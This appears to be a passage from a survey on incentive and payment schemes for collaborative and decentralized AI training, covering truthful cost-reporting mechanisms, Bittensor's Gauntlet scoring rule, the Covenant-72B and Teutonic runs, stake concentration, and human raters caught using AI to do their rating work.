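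*Incentivizing Data Collaboration* (NeurIPS 2025) derives the best scheme for a platform that wants both accuracy and revenue when only the contributors know how good their data is. Each contributor receives the result only if its reported quality exceeds its individual threshold, and then pays a price that depends on how relevant the others' data is to its own task. Withholding the result is wasteful in one sense, since another copy costs nothing, but the threshold is part of the best scheme that keeps reports honest. If contributors can pay to improve their data, each has more reason to do so when the others do. This reduces free-riding, though there may be several equilibria with different levels of effort.

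*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) examines whether truthful rules can end free-riding in federated learning. It models a contributor's loss as K/M + c·m, where m is the number of records the contributor uses, M is the total used by all contributors, c is the contributor's cost per record and K measures the difficulty of the task. Suppose K is 12 million and a scan costs $3. A hospital working alone would minimize its loss by using 2,000 scans. Its loss would then be $12,000, half from the model's errors and half from the cost of the scans.

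If nine such hospitals train together, the organiser penalises any that uses more or fewer scans than would be best for it alone, given the cost it reports. A hospital could get round this by overstating its cost, so there are two more steps:

1. Each hospital pays a fee equal to what the others' data is worth to it. With 18,000 scans in total, errors cost each hospital $667 instead of $6,000, so the fee is $5,333.
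2. The organiser sorts the hospitals into random groups of three. In each group, the one whose reported cost lies between the other two wins a prize funded by the other hospitals' fees. The prize is about $14,200 if the organiser keeps the penalty for honest hospitals close to zero.

The organiser deducts any penalty from the fee, so before the prizes every hospital has the same loss as if it had trained alone on the same number of scans. Its best choice is therefore still to use 2,000 scans. The winners gain $14,200 each from collaborating, and the other two-thirds of the hospitals gain nothing.

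The cost a hospital reports now affects only its chance of winning. That chance is 2F(1 − F), where F is the share of other hospitals reporting a lower cost, so it is highest for a hospital that reports the median cost. Bornstein and colleagues say that a hospital does best by reporting its true cost whatever the others do, but they assume that each hospital thinks its cost is equally likely to be above or below any other's. A hospital that knows its cost is lower than 90% of the others' has an 18% chance of winning if it reports that cost and a 50% chance if it reports the median.

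The experiments trained image classifiers with 16 contributors, who earned the most when they reported their costs honestly. But the simulated contest drew rivals' costs from a distribution centred on each contributor's own true cost, so the assumption about rivals' costs held by design. In a test with ten simulated hospitals and photographs of skin lesions, the scheme cut the average loss by nearly 66% compared with training alone. Bornstein and colleagues don't consider contributors that send false updates. The penalty also works only if the organiser can see how many records each hospital actually uses.

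Ending free-riding also doesn't make the hospitals as well off as they could be. In the example, the nine would do best by collecting 6,000 scans between them, for a loss of $4,000 each. The scheme makes them collect 18,000, for an average loss of about $7,300. If they had free-ridden and split the work of collecting 2,000 scans equally, they would have lost about $6,700 each. As with accuracy shaping, the argument for the extra scans is that they benefit patients.

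**Steering without money.** Maleki and colleagues note that earlier work used budget-balanced payments to reach the equilibrium with the highest total welfare. Their own method uses no payments. Contributors adjust how much data they use after each round of training, and an extra term in the adjustment rule, which fades over time, steers them towards the best available equilibrium. The method can't lead them to an outcome that self-interest doesn't support. In the first example, where eight identical hospitals all receive the same model, every equilibrium has 10,000 records in total, so choosing a better one would change who collects the records but not the model's quality.

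## What happened when open networks paid for training contributions

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays anonymous participants for AI work in its own currency, TAO. Some of them train language models, so the network has tried several ideas from earlier sections with real money. But it mainly pays for computing power and model updates, not for data that contributors own. In the project that built its largest model, the organisers chose the training text, stored it online and assigned pieces of it to contributors, so they knew what honest work should look like. An organiser buying hospital scans doesn't have that knowledge. India's record scheme does pay hospitals, but per record, not by how much each record adds to a model.

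Bittensor consists of *subnets*, each devoted to one task. In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project on the network, counts 128 subnets and puts their total payout at about $1.2 million a day in March 2026. Within each subnet, 41% of the payout goes to the contributors, 41% to the *validators* who score their work, and 18% to the subnet's owner. In an average subnet, the contributors would share about $3,800 a day.

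### How Gauntlet scores an update

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a payment rule for training a language model with contributors whom nobody has vetted. In each round, a contributor trains on some text and uploads an update within a fixed time window. A validator then applies the update by itself to the current model, and measures the model's loss on a random sample of training text before and after:

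loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − β·Δ).

θ is the current model, Δ is the update, L is the loss and β is the step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. If it rises to 2.510, the score is −0.010. This method is similar to the influence payments of Richardson and colleagues, except that the validator adds each contribution to the shared model instead of removing it.

A contributor can get very different scores in adjacent rounds without changing its method, and the validator has time to test only a few contributors in each round. Within a round, though, the ranking is fairly reliable, and contributors that process more text tend to rank higher. The validator therefore feeds only each round's ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which gives every contributor a long-run rating even if it is tested only occasionally.

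Because the validator scores each update alone, two identical updates get the same score. A contributor could copy someone else's upload before the window closes, or submit one update from several accounts, much like the replication attacks on Shapley payments. To prevent this, every account gets its own piece of text to train on in each round. An update should help more on that text than on other text, so the validator compares the two and keeps a running average:

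μ ← γ·μ + (1 − γ)·sign(loss score on assigned text − loss score on random text).

The sign is +1 or −1, and γ sets how much weight older rounds keep. If an honest contributor's update does better on its assigned text than on other text in 80% of rounds, μ settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update was trained on text assigned to someone else, so it does better only about half the time, and μ stays near zero.

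The validator also checks more contributors with tests that take less compute. Missing the time window, sending a file in the wrong format or working from an outdated model multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

A contributor's score is μ times its rating, and its share of the payments is

(score − lowest score)² / (the sum of the same quantity over all contributors).

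Suppose there are three contributors, and one of them copies the best:

| Contributor | μ | Rating | Score | Share without squaring | Share with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on extra text | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 69% |
| Trains on the usual amount | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 40% | 31% |
| Copies the first contributor | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Lidin and colleagues square the scores to encourage someone with ten graphics chips to run one strong account instead of ten weak ones. If scores were proportional to computing power, the single account would have a squared score of 10² = 100, while the ten small accounts would total 10 × 1² = 10. But squaring favors the single account only if scores rise faster than the square root of computing power. If they rise more slowly, splitting up earns more.

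These formulas also don't stop a person with two accounts from training on both accounts' assigned pieces of text and submitting the combined update twice. Each copy should still do better on its own piece than on random text, though by a smaller margin, and both would benefit from the extra training. The simulations didn't test copying. They compared an ordinary contributor with one that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind, and their ratings soon diverged.

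To update the shared model, the validator takes the updates of the 15 highest-scoring contributors, rescales them to the same size so that nobody can dominate by sending enormous numbers, and averages them. It then uses only the direction of the average, up or down, for each number in the model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two risks. A malicious contributor may get past the scoring undetected, and one with a good record can do damage with a single bad update before its score falls. Several validators do the scoring, but contributors depend on the one with the most tokens at stake, which publishes the list of the top 15 and the official copy of the model.

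### The first open run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join, and contributors received tokens with a market price. The table compares this model with one the researchers trained conventionally for the same number of steps, and with published figures for DeMo, the method contributors used to compress their updates. The scores are percentages on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

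| Model | Training text (tokens) | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open run with Gauntlet | 100–200 billion | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Conventional training | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The open run matched conventional training, and its loss fell faster in the first half. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the payments led contributors to process more text than the standard script called for, or to tune their settings. They couldn't measure how much text each contributor used, so the open run may have needed up to two-thirds more text than the conventional one. They also didn't try the same network with flat payments. The run shows that strangers can train a decent model under this payment rule, but it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

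### Covenant-72B

The same team, by then called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet for a much larger model, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. In each round, contributors trained for about 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates over ordinary internet connections.

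The table sets the base model beside two that organisations trained in their own data centres, and INTELLECT-1, which approved contributors trained over the internet:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
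| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |

Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as the centrally trained models it was compared with, which were trained on more text, but those models are old. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

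At least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. In an average round, 24.4 contributors sent updates and the validator used 16.9 of them. It left out nearly a third, partly because it never used more than 20 updates and the organisers deliberately kept more contributors active than they needed, so that someone could step in when another dropped out. Other updates failed the checks because they were poor or looked copied. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many fell into each group, so the share left out isn't a measure of cheating.

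The hardware requirement may have prevented as much abuse as the scoring did. A false identity was useful only if it came with a plausible update, and each honest update required a server with eight expensive chips. An organiser that collects data from phone owners would lack that protection.

### The dispute over payments and control

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own community channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company. Dare and Steeves had written the 2025 Gauntlet paper together. Three people nominally control upgrades to the network, but Dare said Steeves makes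 the decisions.

Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because, he said, they weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens they should have paid out. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism and later restored Dare's moderation powers. He wrote that he wasn't sure what the claim about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controls the network.

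Both men could be right about the payments. As Maymin explains, each subnet has its own token, and since November 2025 the subnet's share of the network's payments has depended on how much money flows into or out of that token. Selling the token therefore lowers the subnet's income. Steeves, or any other large holder, could have reduced Covenant's payments this way without direct control over them. A contributor's pay can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of its updates.

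The value of the pay can also fall. TAO dropped from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and was at about $262 the next morning, so a contributor who had kept its earnings in TAO lost more than a fifth of their value. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*, from the trading site Yellow, reports that Covenant itself sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million. None of the payment rules in earlier sections protects contributors against such a drop, because they all assume that the money used for payment has a fixed value.

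### Money staked and work done

In a larger study, *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) had already questioned how closely Bittensor's payments follow performance. They analysed daily records for about 121,600 accounts across all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. They work at FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI business.

Bittensor's validators put up tokens as a *stake*, and the network weights their scores accordingly. It cuts off scores that lie far above the stake-weighted median, then pays contributors according to the result. Contributors can stake tokens too. If the system rewarded good work, pay should follow performance scores more closely than it follows stake. Lui and Sun found the reverse:

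| Correlation across accounts in a subnet | Contributors | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.50–0.80 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Performance and reward | 0.10–0.30 | about 0.50 |
| Stake and performance | about 0 | 0.45–0.65 |

Some of the causation may be reversed, since contributors who earn a lot of tokens have more to stake. The performance score is also an imperfect measure, because for contributors it reflects how much validators agree about them, and for validators how much they agree with one another. As with any rule that pays for agreement, validators can be paid for agreeing on something false.

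Here a few people might be enough to produce a false agreement. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority. A group that small could decide which contributors get paid. Lui and Sun suggest tying rewards more closely to performance and capping each account's counted stake at the 88th percentile. Their data ends the day before Bittensor introduced separate tokens for each subnet, so the figures may not describe the network that Covenant left.

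### When the winner takes everything

Another Bittensor subnet, number 9, began using a simpler rule in 2024. Each contributor trained a complete model, and whoever trained the best one received all the rewards. Its operators, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that the subnet produced models of up to 14 billion parameters, but that the winner-takes-all rewards "encouraged model hoarding". They give no figures on how common this was.

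A leader that has trained a second, better model has an incentive to withhold it. The leader already receives the full reward, so it earns nothing more by publishing the improvement, and rivals could use it as a starting point. The leader does better to wait until someone overtakes it. As a result, the group gets improvements later than it could have, and others spend computing power rediscovering them.

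The operators' replacement splits one large model among contributors, each of whom trains a few layers. A validator secretly picks a contributor, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Contributors earn a fixed amount for each unit of work that passes. They have nothing to hoard, but Quinque and colleagues note that they also have no room to invent a better method, since the validator must be able to reproduce the work. Gauntlet instead lets contributors depart from the standard script and judges them mostly by results.

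Quinque and colleagues also designed a credit rule inspired by the Shapley value. The system sends each batch of text through a random sequence of contributors, one per layer, and records the loss, so contributors whose batches regularly end with a high loss stand out. In a toy simulation with 25 contributors, the bad ones were easy to spot, but the researchers had assumed that each bad contributor would raise the loss by 10%. Honest contributors in the same layer as a cheat also looked better than they were, because they were being compared with a worse one. The first release did not include the rule.

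Winner-takes-all payment then returned to Covenant's old subnet. Steeves rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic four days after the company left, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*. The contributor with the leading model receives all of the subnet's payments until another model beats it. Contributors can use any hardware, method and training text.

Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026. Challengers started from the reigning model and tried to improve it. The validator tested both models on the same passages, which it selected using a code from the blockchain's record of the submission, so nobody could prepare for those passages. The challenger won only if its average loss was lower by more than 0.0015 after allowing for chance, so a copy of the reigning model with a little noise added would earn nothing.

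The 2,163 duels produced 203 new champions. The final model, with 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for the much larger Covenant-72B. The comparison is weak evidence about which payment rule works better, since contributors were free to use better text than Covenant had, including text written by stronger models. Dendrite Holdings don't say whether anyone checked the training text for benchmark questions. The best model was the 191st champion, even though every later champion had beaten its predecessor under the rules, possibly because the organisers changed the mix of test text during the contest. The rules also leave contributors with the same reason to hold back improvements as on subnet 9.

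### Paid trainers who let AI do the work

Contributors on Bittensor weren't selling data, so they had little opportunity to fabricate it. Companies that buy human judgement do have the problem described in the first section, where a fixed price per item makes invented work the most profitable.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, describes contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to help OpenAI improve its models. Some projects have more than 10,000 contractors. The rules forbid them to use AI, but two contractors said that colleagues had lost their jobs for doing so, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which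 employed two of the people interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

A handful of anonymous interviews and some internal documents show that contractors' use of AI is hard to detect, but they can't show how common it is. One document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell contractors what gave them away. A careful cheat can get around these checks by editing the text and waiting before submitting it.

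The scoring rules in earlier sections would help with some of this. Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes picked answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst. A rule that pays for agreement beyond chance would give the random answers nothing on average. It would do less well against AI-written work, because contractors who consult the same chatbot tend to give the same answers. If enough of them do it, the rule will pay them for agreeing with one another and penalise those who did the work themselves.
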